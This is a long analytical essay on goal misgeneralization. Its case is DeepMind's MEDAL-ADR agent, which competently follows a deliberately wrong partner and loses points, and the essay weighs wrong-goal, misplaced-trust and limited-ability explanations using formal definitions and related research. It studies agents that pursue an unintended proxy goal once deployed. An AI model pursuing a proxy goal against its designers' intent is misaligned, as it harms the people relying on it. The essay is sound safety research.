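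The anti-expert can make a normal-looking lap because there are five spheres. With four, each sphere would have two correct neighbours and only one wrong choice, the sphere opposite, so a partner that was always wrong would have to shuttle between two spheres. That would look odd to an agent that had only ever seen full laps. The agent cannot spot the anti-expert from the positions of the spheres, because the simulation places them at random and the training tasks included routes that crossed themselves. As long as the anti-expert keeps to the star, the agent's points are the only sign that anything is wrong.

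### The same agent with its view upside down

Shah and colleagues contrast the anti-expert with the flipped view that left the agent stuck near the top of the map. The agent's LIDAR covers everything from straight down to straight up, so a vertical flip presumably makes the ground appear above the agent and the open sky below. The researchers give one example of this failure and do not include it in the scored comparison of partners.

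Both tests put the agent in a situation it had never trained for. Flipping the view scrambles the link between what the agent senses and how it should move, and all its skills depend on that link. The anti-expert doesn't change the agent's senses or the physics of the world, so the agent can still jump over obstacles, track an avatar and enter a sphere as it did in training, but it uses these skills to reach spheres that reduce its score.

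By the formula above, an agent that follows the anti-expert has 0 points at its second sphere and a negative score from its third. It soon falls behind an agent that does nothing, which usually ends an episode with 0 or 1 point.

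## The view that the agents learned the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues conclude that an agent that loses points this skilfully has the right skills but the wrong goal. They define both "goal" and "capability", their word for a skill, purely in terms of behaviour, so their conclusion is not a claim about what the agent wants. These definitions make their argument much harder to dismiss than the everyday meanings would.

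### Capabilities and goals

Shah and colleagues define a model as capable of a task if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training a new model from scratch. Tuning might mean a little extra training or, for a language model, a better prompt. The definition covers abilities that the model isn't using. For example, MEDAL-ADR doesn't stand guard beside a sphere, but a little extra training would probably teach it to, so it counts as capable of doing so. Shah and colleagues call the definition provisional because it is hard to say what a capability is in a neural network.

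A goal is any task that an observer could view the model's behaviour as solving, which means that the model already does the task well without tuning. The idea draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. The network need not represent the goal internally or desire anything. The same behaviour can fit several goals, and a model's goals can differ between settings.

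Goal misgeneralization then has a precise meaning. It occurs in a test setting when three things are true:

- The model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires there.
- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

### Three requirements for a convincing example

Shah and colleagues also set three practical requirements for their examples. A model that learned to behave well in training must behave badly in the new setting, with no further training. It must clearly keep some of its capabilities. And observers must be able to attribute a goal to it, meaning a non-trivial task on which it scores near-optimally.

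MEDAL-ADR easily meets the requirement of behaving badly. It usually visits the spheres correctly on the first attempt with an expert, but scores far below a random policy with an anti-expert. It also keeps the two capabilities the paper lists, traversing the environment and imitating another agent.

The requirement of an attributable goal is harder to establish. The goal must be "non-trivial" because any behaviour is perfect for some task. An observer could have said that the agent with the upside-down view was excellent at staying near the top of the map, but an agent that had stopped working altogether could do that just as well. Keeping up with a moving bot through a world full of obstacles takes skill, so it is a much better candidate for a goal.

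Shah and colleagues published the agent's points and videos of its behaviour, but no direct measure of following, such as how often the agent's next sphere was also its partner's. The points are indirect evidence of following. An agent that enters spheres at random loses about a fifth of a point per visit, while one that follows the anti-expert loses a whole point. An agent can do much worse than random only if it tracks something that is reliably wrong, and the anti-expert was the obvious candidate.

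### Why following counts as a goal

A natural objection is that following is a skill, like jumping over an obstacle, and that calling it a goal explains nothing. The paper lists imitation both as the agent's misgeneralized goal and as one of its capabilities. This is consistent with the definitions, since a goal is a capability that the model displays without tuning. But the definitions don't explain why this capability, rather than walking or jumping, deserves to be called the goal.

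With either partner, the agent walked, avoided obstacles, tracked the other avatar and copied its route, and in DeepMind's earlier tests it remembered wrong routes as well as right ones. These skills took it round the spheres in the correct order when it was with the expert, but wherever the anti-expert went when it was with that partner. The agent jumped over an obstacle to keep up with its partner, but it didn't abandon its partner to reach a correct sphere. Keeping up with the partner, unlike jumping, therefore describes what the other skills were for.

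This argument is about how the agents' behaviour is organised, and some researchers require more than that before they attribute goals to an agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a policy as planning towards "internally-represented goals" if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. Some agents do this explicitly, using one learned model to predict the outcomes of their actions and another to rate those outcomes. MEDAL-ADR has no such separate model. According to the paper, it is an open question how much a single network trained in this way plans implicitly.

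*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* provides a little evidence from inside the network. It reports a "goal neuron" in the agent's memory, where "goal" just means a sphere. The neuron became active when the agent entered a sphere and stayed active while it was inside, whatever reward it received. This neuron therefore does not distinguish correct visits from incorrect ones, though some of the other 511 units may. The finding does not show that the network represents either "visit the spheres in the correct order" or "follow the partner" as an aim, and Shah and colleagues do not claim that the network does.

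### Why skill made the score worse

A less skilful agent would have lost fewer points. An agent that follows the anti-expert perfectly has 2 − k points after k visits, so the faster it reaches spheres, the lower its score. The table gives rough scores for a five-sphere game, calculated from the scoring rules and the expert bot's pace of about 24 visits per episode.

| Behaviour | Visits | Approximate score |
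|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |
| Visits spheres at random at the bot's pace | 24 | −3 |
| Follows the anti-expert at half the bot's pace | 12 | −10 |
| Follows the anti-expert at the bot's pace | 24 | −22 |
| Follows the expert at the bot's pace | 24 | 24 |

Good navigation alone does limited harm, as the random visitor shows. A policy that moves at random does even better than the random visitor, because it seldom reaches a sphere. The heavy losses come from navigating well to a consistently wrong destination.

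Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Shah and colleagues never formally specify a reference value for poor performance, although they do show a random policy's score in this example. Marklund and colleagues doubt that a random policy is a good general baseline, because random actions do almost nothing in some environments and could wreck others. They call performance detrimental when it is worse than what would have happened if nobody had deployed an agent. In GoalCycle3D the two baselines are nearly the same, since an absent agent earns nothing, and an agent that follows the anti-expert scores far below both.

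Marklund and colleagues also expect an agent with a mistaken goal to do less damage than an equally capable malicious one. MEDAL-ADR seems to be an exception mainly because the researchers paired it with the worst possible leader, an anti-expert. Following this partner took the agent to a wrong sphere every time, and an agent trying to lose points could hardly do worse. A follower does about as well as whoever it follows, so with a partner that was wrong only occasionally, the same goal would still have earned the agent plenty of points.

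### Why training did not rule out the wrong goal

The agent's behaviour in training fits two goals, "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "do what the partner does". When the expert was visible, an agent with either goal would go to the same sphere. When the expert was hidden, an agent that repeated what it had just seen would still visit the spheres in the correct order. The designers rewarded only correct visits, but an agent with either goal would have earned about as many points. The reward therefore underspecified the goal, as in the flight-booking example.

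*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account. It calls the designers' goal the true goal and the unintended one the proxy goal. A training task is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. An agent never gets a signal against pursuing the proxy goal from such tasks, however long it trains on them.

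Their theorem covers training that includes a few tasks on which the goals come apart. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the other quantities are:

- α is the share of training tasks on which pursuing the proxy can cost more than some amount C of the true return. The remaining tasks are non-distinguishing.
- β is the share of such tasks after deployment.
- ε is how far below the best possible average return a policy may fall and still count as well trained.

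If α ≤ ε, then some well-trained policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short of the best possible true return. This is because a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing tasks and at most 1 on each distinguishing task, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε.

No visible partner misled MEDAL-ADR in training, but the anti-expert misled it in every test episode. If the tasks that separate the two goals are those with a misleading partner, they made up none of the training tasks (α = 0) and all of the test tasks (β = 1), so even a tolerance of zero would not have excluded the proxy.

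The theorem does not fit this agent perfectly. Its main version assumes that the policy can see which task it is in, whereas GoalCycle3D hides the correct order. The two goals also did not earn exactly the same reward. An agent that knew the order could have gone slightly faster than the expert by touching only the edge of each sphere, and an agent that could experiment could have earned points when it had no demonstration to remember. DeepMind's agents eventually exploited such opportunities in the small four-sphere world. But an agent could have earned these extra points by acting independently of a good partner, without ever learning to leave a bad one.

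Underspecification shows that the agent could have learned the wrong goal, but doesn't explain why it did. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. Following a partner is plausibly such a proxy. The agent can tell at almost any moment whether it is keeping up with a visible partner, and the attention loss had already trained its memory to track the partner's position. But it needs several visits, typically dozens of steps apart, to work out the correct order.

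One of their own experiments shows that the reward alone does not always determine which goal an agent learns. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. In training, the rewarded object had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward did not favour either feature. The agent's preference for colour must have come from the network or the learning algorithm.

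### A definition that does not require ability

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization differently. A policy qualifies if it earns low reward in the new setting and its behaviour looks more like that of an agent pursuing some goal than that of a mere "device", a policy that isn't optimising anything. To make the comparison, they calculate the probability of the observed path τ in two ways:

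p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the weight an observer gives each possibility in advance. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

They tried this in a small gridworld. One policy kept going to where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that it was an agent. Another had memorised a single route and moved randomly when it started somewhere else, and its probability was about 0.07. The method therefore distinguished a wrong goal from a loss of competence, at least in a world simple enough to list every possible goal.

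Langosco and colleagues' framework would be much harder to apply to MEDAL-ADR. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that systems with several agents do not fit naturally into it. The second problem matters in GoalCycle3D because the goal in question is to follow another player. Still, an agent that pursues a moving bot around obstacles for most of an episode would surely look more like an agent than a device, and its reward was clearly low.

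Langosco and colleagues do not ask whether the policy could have achieved the intended goal. Shah and colleagues deliberately added the requirement that it could have, because they would describe a model that can't pursue the intended goal as having failed in capability. This requirement makes the anti-expert case harder to classify. Being able to cross the world and imitate a partner is not enough to find the correct order when the partner is wrong. The agent must also notice its penalties and use them to choose different spheres.

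Shah and colleagues argue that because the agent receives its reward as an input, it could in principle easily realise that it is going wrong. This shows that the agent had the information, but their definition also requires that developers could quickly tune it to use that information, and they report no attempt to do so. Their practical requirement is looser. The agent needs only some clear capabilities, which it has whether or not it could have solved the task alone. The case clearly counts as goal misgeneralization for Langosco and colleagues, but under Shah and colleagues' definition it depends on an ability that their experiment did not test.

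### Following the partner or repeating the demonstration

If the agent learned a wrong goal, it should be possible to say which one. Shah and colleagues list the goal as "imitate demonstration" in their paper and call it "follow the red agent" in a blog post about the same work (the partner is red in their animation). Both goals would lead to the same behaviour in the anti-expert experiment, because the partner never left and behaved the same way throughout. They would lead to different behaviour in the episodes from DeepMind's preprint in which the partner disappeared or switched to a wrong route halfway through.

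| Proposed goal | Partner right, then gone | Partner wrong, then gone | Partner right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the correct order | Continue correctly | Abandon the wrong route | Keep to the correct order |
| Stay with the partner | No prediction | No prediction | Follow into error |
| Repeat the route first shown | Continue correctly | Repeat the wrong route | Keep to the correct order |
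| Copy the partner's latest route, from memory if necessary | Continue correctly | Repeat the wrong route | Follow into error |
| *What the agent did* | *Continued correctly* | *Repeated the wrong route* | *Followed into error* |

If the agent's goal were literally to "follow the red agent", it would have nothing to do once the red agent had gone. It might stop, or wait for its partner to return, but MEDAL-ADR kept going round the spheres. "Imitate demonstration" fits this behaviour better, provided that the demonstration is whatever the partner has done most recently. If it means the route the partner showed first, the agent would have ignored the partner's later change of course instead of following it.

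Only the goal of copying the latest route fits all three episodes, but it is the most complicated of the proposals, it was fitted to the results after the fact, and each result is a single episode. It also closely resembles a description of the strategy the agent learned in training, which was to follow the expert when it was there and carry on from memory when it wasn't. Attributing a goal to a system is most useful when it helps predict what the system will do somewhere new, and a goal that only restates the training strategy adds little to those predictions.

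New tests could distinguish properly between the proposals. Langosco and colleagues ran such tests on an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right, so they made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, which favours the explanation that it was simply moving right.

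An equivalent test for MEDAL-ADR would use a partner that completes a few laps, then walks to an empty corner and stays there. An agent whose goal is to stay with its partner should follow it to the corner, while an agent that only copies which spheres its partner enters should keep doing laps. Shah and colleagues paired the agent with a randomly moving bot, but the points they report cannot show whether the agent stayed near it.

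Even a clear result from that test would not rule out that the agent has the right goal but a mistaken belief about its partner. The agent might pursue the correct order but treat its partner's latest movements as the best evidence of what that order is. It would then continue a correct route, repeat a wrong one and follow its partner into error, exactly as MEDAL-ADR did.

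## The view that the agents reasonably trusted a partner that had never been wrong

Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind accept that MEDAL-ADR misgeneralizes when it follows a bad partner. But they call the behaviour "unsurprising", because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts and so would not be expected to learn to doubt them.

The team does not take the argument further, but its papers could be used to make a stronger version. They describe the training as memory-based meta-learning, which produces a network that can learn within an episode using only its memory. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, this network is capable of "(approximately) Bayes-optimal cultural transmission". A Bayes-optimal strategy assigns each possible situation a probability based on how common it is, updates those probabilities after every observation,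 and takes the action with the highest expected reward. If MEDAL-ADR has learned such a strategy, it follows the anti-expert because its training made the partner's route the best available evidence of the correct order.

### How training can produce Bayesian behaviour

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides the theory behind this claim. In one of its examples, a network predicts each toss of a coin without being told the coin's bias. Every training episode uses a new coin with a randomly chosen bias, and the network's memory resets between episodes. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions.

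Learning the bias of any one coin is useless here. The best strategy, averaged over many episodes, is to weigh every possible bias by how well it fits the tosses so far. With θ standing for the hidden bias, the best prediction is

P(next toss | tosses so far) = Σ P(next toss | θ) × P(θ | tosses so far), summed over the possible values of θ.

Bayes' rule gives the last term. If all biases are equally common, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so after three heads in a row it is 4/5. Training pushes the network towards this rule because it has the smallest average error. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 LSTM units on this task, and its memory states formed a pattern that closely resembled a running tally of heads and tails.

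The same reasoning applies to an agent that chooses actions, with total reward in place of prediction error. In GoalCycle3D, θ includes the correct order of the spheres, and the partner's movements are evidence about that order.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 small tasks whose optimal strategies they could calculate. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin. The other four were "two-armed bandits", in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps. For each task they trained ten LSTM networks and compared them with the optimum. The networks made almost identical predictions to the optimal ones, and earned essentially the same reward in the bandit tasks.

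The researchers also compared the internal workings of the two systems by fitting a map from the memory states of one to those of the other and checking whether the mapped states led to the same outputs. The Bayes-optimal programs reproduced the trained networks well, but the networks did not always reproduce the programs accurately, probably because the networks keep distinctions that don't matter. For instance, a network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, although both amount to two heads in three tosses. The match in behaviour is stronger evidence than this internal comparison, because in the bandit tasks even untrained networks had memory states that mapped closely onto the optimal ones.

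### How far the theory applies to MEDAL-ADR

Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal strategy and training finds it. They warn that one or both conditions may fail in more complex tasks. GoalCycle3D is far more complex than a choice between two options, and nobody can calculate its optimal strategy exactly.

MEDAL-ADR was also clearly not Bayes-optimal when the expert was hidden before showing enough of the route. A Bayes-optimal agent would usually have experimented at that point, as DeepMind's agents eventually learned to do in the small four-sphere world, but MEDAL-ADR could not solve the task alone. So "approximately Bayes-optimal" fairly describes how it used a demonstration, but not everything it did.

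The trust argument still holds, because it depends only on the narrower claim that following a visible partner was the best policy in training. The scoring rules support that claim, since almost any penalty an agent received with the expert in sight was a reason to follow the expert more closely.

### A worked example of trust

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 per cent of partners in training mislead, and that an agent following one of them loses a point at every sphere after the first, which always scores. The other 99 per cent are reliable, but an agent following one still loses a point at 5 per cent of spheres by accident, perhaps by brushing against the wrong sphere on the way.

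A penalty is then 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely with a misleading partner as with a reliable one. The odds that the partner is misleading start at 1 to 99, and each penalty multiplies them by 20. They are 20 to 99 (about 17 per cent) after one penalty and 400 to 99 (about 80 per cent) after two. The table gives the same calculation for three training histories.

| Penalties in a row | 1 in 100 partners misleads | 1 in a million misleads | No partner misleads |
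|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 0.002% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 3 | 99% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 76% | 0% |

To decide whether to keep following, the agent also has to consider the points at stake. If q is the probability that the partner is misleading, the next sphere on the partner's route is worth, on average,

(1 − q) × (0.95 − 0.05) − q = 0.9 − 1.9q points.

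The expected value of the next sphere is positive as long as q is below about 47 per cent. An agent that had met one misleading partner in a hundred should keep following after a single penalty, because the next sphere is still worth about 0.58 points. After a second penalty, the next sphere is worth about −0.62 points, so the agent would do better to stand still.

When no partner has ever misled the agent, the starting odds that one will are zero, and they stay at zero however many times they are multiplied by 20. After 20 penalties the agent would still attribute each one to accident and expect 0.9 points from the next sphere. If misleading partners had turned up even once in a million episodes (the middle column), an ideal reasoner would in principle become suspicious after five penalties, and an anti-expert episode can contain more than 20.

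### Was trust the only optimal strategy?

The calculation describes an ideal reasoner that applies Bayes' rule everywhere, but training pushes a network to match that reasoner only in situations that come up during it. A second agent could behave exactly like MEDAL-ADR but abandon its partner after five penalties in a row. With an accident rate of 5 per cent, an agent following a reliable partner would receive five penalties in a row about once in 3.2 million attempts. The second agent would therefore have earned practically the same reward in training as one that trusted its partner unconditionally.

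Trusting the partner was optimal in training, but training did not require the agents to keep trusting it through 20 penalties. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network's response to a combination of input and memory that never occurred in training depends on how the network happens to generalise. Their central result also assumes that the training covered the true situation, and it did not cover a world with an anti-expert.

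*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by several of the same researchers, questions whether Bayes-optimality is the right standard for such situations. It distinguishes risk, where an agent can work out the probabilities, from ambiguity, where it can't. A roulette wheel involves risk, while a partner of a kind the agent has never met involves ambiguity. A Bayes-optimal agent treats the two alike and acts in a new situation as if it knew the probabilities.

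They describe an alternative agent that considers several sets of starting probabilities and judges each action by the set under which it does worst. If such an agent used all three columns of the table, the first column would determine its choice, and it would leave its partner after two penalties. To train agents that respond to ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues propose giving them advice from a committee of models whose members disagree in unfamiliar situations. In simple decision-making experiments, this modified training made agents sensitive to ambiguity.

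MEDAL-ADR may behave much as a Bayesian agent would if it were certain that partners never mislead. Most people would want an agent to be less certain than that, however good its past partners had been, which weakens the claim that MEDAL-ADR's trust was reasonable.

### An optimal strategy can still be the unintended one

MEDAL-ADR's failure can still be called goal misgeneralization even if its strategy was perfectly optimal in training, because Shah and colleagues require their examples to involve a model that learned to behave well in training. More than one strategy would have worked there, and the agent learned one that loses points when its partner is incorrect. The strategy was a sensible response to the training tasks, which helps explain the failure and suggests that developers should change the range of partners used in training.

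### A false belief or a different goal

The two views disagree about what the agent learned. On the trust view, the agent aims at the correct order but falsely believes that its partner's route reveals it. On the wrong-goal view, the agent copies its partner without aiming at the correct order. "Belief" and "aim" here are shorthand for patterns in how the agent behaves when its circumstances change.

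Suppose two drivers follow their satnav home every evening. One wants to get home and believes the satnav is reliable, while the other just likes following its directions. They drive identically until the evening the satnav directs them the wrong way. The driver who wants to get home should eventually turn round. But if nothing can shake her belief that the satnav is reliable, she will keep going, and an observer couldn't tell her from the other driver.

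MEDAL-ADR's very low average score in the anti-expert experiment suggests that it usually kept following its partner through a long series of penalties. If it has a belief about partners, the penalties hardly change it, and an agent whose belief doesn't change behaves just like one that simply copies.

One episode in the preprint is harder to explain as reasonable trust. After a partner had shown a wrong route and left, the agent kept repeating the route alone and losing points. In training, losing points while alone would normally have meant that the agent had misremembered the demonstration, and trusting the partner is no reason to ignore that possibility. The agent may have been unable to work out another order, but that would be a failure of ability.

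One test that could separate the two views better would use a partner that is correct but very slow, in a small empty world where the agent remembers routes well. After a lap or two, an agent that aims at the correct order could earn more by going ahead, and believing that the partner is right would give it no reason to wait. An agent that aims to keep copying its partner's current movements should stay behind it. Overtaking would not be conclusive, because an agent that aims to repeat the demonstrated order as fast as possible would also overtake.

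A second test would repeat the episode in which a correct partner turned wrong, but vary the number of correct laps before the change. The correct order never changed during a training episode, so each rewarded lap gives an agent that aims at the correct order more reason to keep to it when the partner departs from it. Such an agent should resist more often after five correct laps than after one, whereas an agent that merely copies the latest route should switch equally often after either. In the one published episode of this kind, the agent switched after 900 steps of correct demonstration. This is weak evidence for copying, though an agent with an unreliable memory might sensibly defer to a partner that had always been right.

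Researchers could examine the part of the network that estimates how much reward each action will bring. If that estimate stayed high while the agent followed an anti-expert, this would suggest that the agent still expected a reward for following. If the estimate fell with each penalty and the agent followed anyway, a false belief would be a poor explanation.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports a small piece of evidence for this view. The "goal neuron" in the agent's memory became active at every sphere, whatever the reward, but an appendix adds that its response varied in strength. When the agent was alone, the neuron responded more weakly if the agent lost a point or entered the same sphere twice. When the partner was present, penalties did not weaken the response. The team hypothesizes that the neuron anticipates reward. If that is correct, the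 network kept predicting reward while the partner was present, as the trust view implies. But the evidence comes from one neuron in a handful of plotted episodes. An agent that only copied its partner could also have such a neuron, because the agent's memory also feeds the part of the network that estimates reward, and that part can predict points without influencing where the agent goes.

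## The view that the failure was one of ability, not of goals

Saying that the agent had the wrong goal implies that it could have used its skills to pursue the right one. This is doubtful for MEDAL-ADR, because the agent couldn't find the correct order when it was alone. An anti-expert helps no more than an absent partner unless the agent can learn from the penalties, so the intended task may have been too hard for the agent.

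### Was the intended task within reach?

The agent visited spheres when it was alone, but not in the way a player testing possible orders would. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* plots a solo episode in which the agent entered the same sphere twice. The second visit earned nothing and gave it no information about the order.

Under Shah and colleagues' own definition, this would be a "capability generalization failure" if the agent could not do the task even after a little tuning. They describe the intended goal as "navigate to rewarding points". When its partner is an anti-expert, the agent must work out a hidden order without help to do that, a skill they do not attribute to it.

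Other well-known examples don't have this problem. A CoinRun agent that runs past a coin to the end of the level could surely have touched the coin.

In more recent work, Abdel Sadek and colleagues make slightly different checks before they attribute a low score to goal misgeneralization. The policy must perform well on levels where the true and proxy goals agree, and it must still do well by the proxy goal where they differ. In a game where a mouse collects keys to open chests, the proxy goal is hard to define, so they count the keys the mouse is carrying. The mouse can reach at most three chests on the relevant levels, so if it carries more than three keys, it is probably giving key collection too much priority.

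MEDAL-ADR would pass checks like these, since it does well with an expert and follows an anti-expert competently. But passing would show only that it is good at following, and finding the order takes a different skill.

### What the penalties revealed

The agent at least received enough information to find the order. The following example is deduced from the scoring rules, not taken from an experiment. Suppose the correct order is 1-2-3-4-5 and a player follows an anti-expert to spheres 1, 3, 5 and 2. There are 12 possible orders at the start, ignoring direction, and each penalty rules out every order in which the last two spheres visited are neighbours.

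| Sphere | Points | What the player can deduce | Orders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | Nothing, because the first sphere always scores | 12 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 and 3 are not neighbours | 6 |
| 5 | −1 | 3 and 5 are not neighbours | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 and 2 are not neighbours | 1 |

After the second penalty, sphere 3 must lie between 2 and 4, since it is next to neither 1 nor 5. That leaves 1-2-3-4-5 and 1-4-3-2-5. Spheres 2 and 5 are neighbours in 1-4-3-2-5, so the third penalty rules it out.

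An ideal player now has −2 points and knows the order. If it leaves its partner and makes 16 correct visits, it has +14 points after 20 visits, while a player that keeps following has −18.

A more capable player would stop following its partner earlier. After the second penalty, the player is in sphere 5, and sphere 1 is next to 5 in both of the remaining orders, so going there is certain to earn a point. Even after the first penalty, each of the three untried spheres has a two-in-three chance of being correct if the player ignores what its partner is doing, so picking one at random would gain a third of a point on average.

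The deduction doesn't require a long memory either. At the expert bot's pace in a flat world, a player would incur all three penalties within about 230 steps of the first point, well inside the 800-step stretches that the team used to train the agent's memory. A player that knew its partner was always wrong could even avoid the penalties by watching the partner's first three moves from a distance and ruling out the same orders.

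Shah and colleagues illustrate a similar idea with the behaviour they would have liked to see, in which the agent follows the anti-expert to two spheres, loses a point at the second and then explores for itself.

This shows that the information was available. The ideal player also knows that the order is a cycle, that both directions score, and what a penalty implies about neighbours. MEDAL-ADR would have had to learn all of that, or a rough equivalent, in training that rewarded it for following its partner instead.

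### Evidence for and against a lack of ability

The agent's inability to find the order does not explain why it kept following its partner. It could have lost fewer points without knowing the order. If it had stopped visiting spheres after its second penalty, it would have finished the example above with −1 point instead of −18.

These networks can also learn to stay away from spheres, as the agents trained without an expert did. Those agents learned it gradually, as training changed their weights, whereas MEDAL-ADR would have had to switch from following to avoiding within a single episode. A defender of the ability view could reasonably count that switch as another skill MEDAL-ADR lacked.

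The episode in which a correct partner switched to the wrong order is harder to explain as a lack of ability. The agent could continue in the correct order when such a partner left, so doing so seems to have been within its ability without further tuning. This episode deserves more weight than the agent's failure when alone, because here the agent did not need to discover anything.

Neither of these single episodes establishes, however, that the agent still remembered the order when its partner went wrong.

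Defenders of the ability view could also fall back on a narrower claim, that the agent couldn't act on its memory while a partner was in view. In training, following a visible expert and relying on an accurate memory always led to the same sphere, so the agent never had to choose between them.

It is hard to say whether this narrower fault would be one of ability or of goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses a similar overlap in agents that propose targets for themselves and then judge which ones to pursue. It argues that judging a target takes capability, because the agent must understand whether and how it can reach the target, and that better judgement therefore reduces both kinds of failure. MEDAL-ADR has no separate component for judging targets, but deciding whether the partner's next sphere is worth visiting is a comparable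 task. An agent that does this badly will look as if it has the wrong goal.

Some agents learned to experiment in the small four-sphere world, which is evidence that a network of this design can find the order unaided. It doesn't show that MEDAL-ADR could, because those agents played an easier game and had no curriculum that kept them dependent on a partner.

Still, MEDAL-ADR may have been close to learning the skill, since it had already learned to follow and remember, as those agents did before they experimented. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* calls what the agent had learned a "prior" and suggests fine-tuning it to produce experimentation. If a little solo practice were enough to teach it the skill, the agent would count as capable under Shah and colleagues' definition, even though it failed when alone.

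Their definition compares tuning with learning from scratch, and the answer depends on what "from scratch" means. Agents trained alone from scratch never learned to experiment, so almost any success with MEDAL-ADR would be quick by comparison. A new agent trained with an expert in a small world would be a much tougher standard.

### A habit cued by the partner

More radically, the agent may have no goal at all, only a habit. In psychology, a habit is a response that a cue triggers regardless of how valuable its outcome currently is. Seeing a partner would trigger following, and the partner's disappearance would trigger repeating the latest route.

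Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, come close to this view. Citing the MEDAL-ADR preprint, they argue that faithful imitation can emerge from trial-and-error learning in "non-deliberative decision architectures". They apply this to both practical and ritual copying. Their claim is about how simple an imitator can be, so it makes habit a plausible explanation of the agent's behaviour but does not rule out a goal.

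Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that agents that learn without an explicit model of their environment, as MEDAL-ADR did, react to stimuli without modelling what will happen next, much as people do when they think fast. But they see a kind of intentionality in this behaviour despite the lack of explicit planning.

Calling a trained system an "agent" can prejudge the question. *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”* recommends the more neutral word "policy". The post points out that researchers were already using "agent" in 1995, before deep learning, so they can't have chosen the word after finding that such training produces goal-directed thinking. This is a fair warning about vocabulary, but it doesn't settle what any particular network has learned.

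A habit of following whatever avatar is in sight doesn't explain why MEDAL-ADR kept going round a wrong route after its partner had left. DeepMind's team also believes that model-free training of this sort can produce an implicit model in the network's memory, so the trained agent may contain something like a model even though its training algorithm didn't use one.

The behaviour fits well with a more elaborate habit, which has one routine for when the partner is visible and another for when it isn't. Shah and colleagues define a goal purely by behaviour, so they could accept that the agent acts from habit and still say that its goal is to imitate. The habit view conflicts only with the stronger claim that the network represents an aim and chooses actions to achieve it.

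The distinction can matter in practice, as a follow-up to Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment illustrates. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. When offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. Within each set of 100 agents, only the random seed differed.

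How the agents detected the object largely explained their choices. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either colour channel. Agents that relied on green tended to go for a green line, and those that relied on red for a red one. An agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Still, describing many of these agents as responding to the red channel predicts more about their behaviour than describing them as wanting yellow objects.

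Following may have a similar origin in MEDAL-ADR. The attention loss made the partner's position prominent in the agent's memory, which could have made the partner a convenient cue. The maze results are also a reason not to generalise from one trained agent, since MEDAL-ADR trained with another seed might respond differently to a bad partner. The comparison is limited because the maze agents had no memory and no partner.

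### Looking inside the agent's memory

DeepMind's team examined the agent's memory and found what it calls a "social neuron", whose activity indicates whether the partner is present. The researchers ran the trained agent for 200 episodes, with the partner leaving at random times, and recorded the 512 numbers its memory produced at each step. They trained a classifier on 70 per cent of these records to tell whether the partner was present, and tested it on the rest. The classifier learned a weight for each neuron, and a few neurons received more than 90 per cent of the total.

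The team then replaced the activity of either these few neurons or all the others with random values. The classifier could reliably detect the partner from the social neurons alone. In a sample episode, these neurons' activity changed sharply when the partner left.

An agent would need a signal like this to switch between following and remembering. The signal fits the habit view, in which the partner's presence is the cue, but an agent with a goal or a belief about its partner would need it too. The team also scrambled only the recorded data it fed to the classifier, and never altered the neurons while the agent was acting. The experiment therefore shows that the memory contains the information, but not that the agent uses these neurons to decide what to do.

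The team found the "goal neuron" by looking at how the activity of neurons in the memory varied over an episode. The neuron responds at every sphere, whatever the reward, so it does not detect success, and its name is not evidence that the network represents the intended goal.

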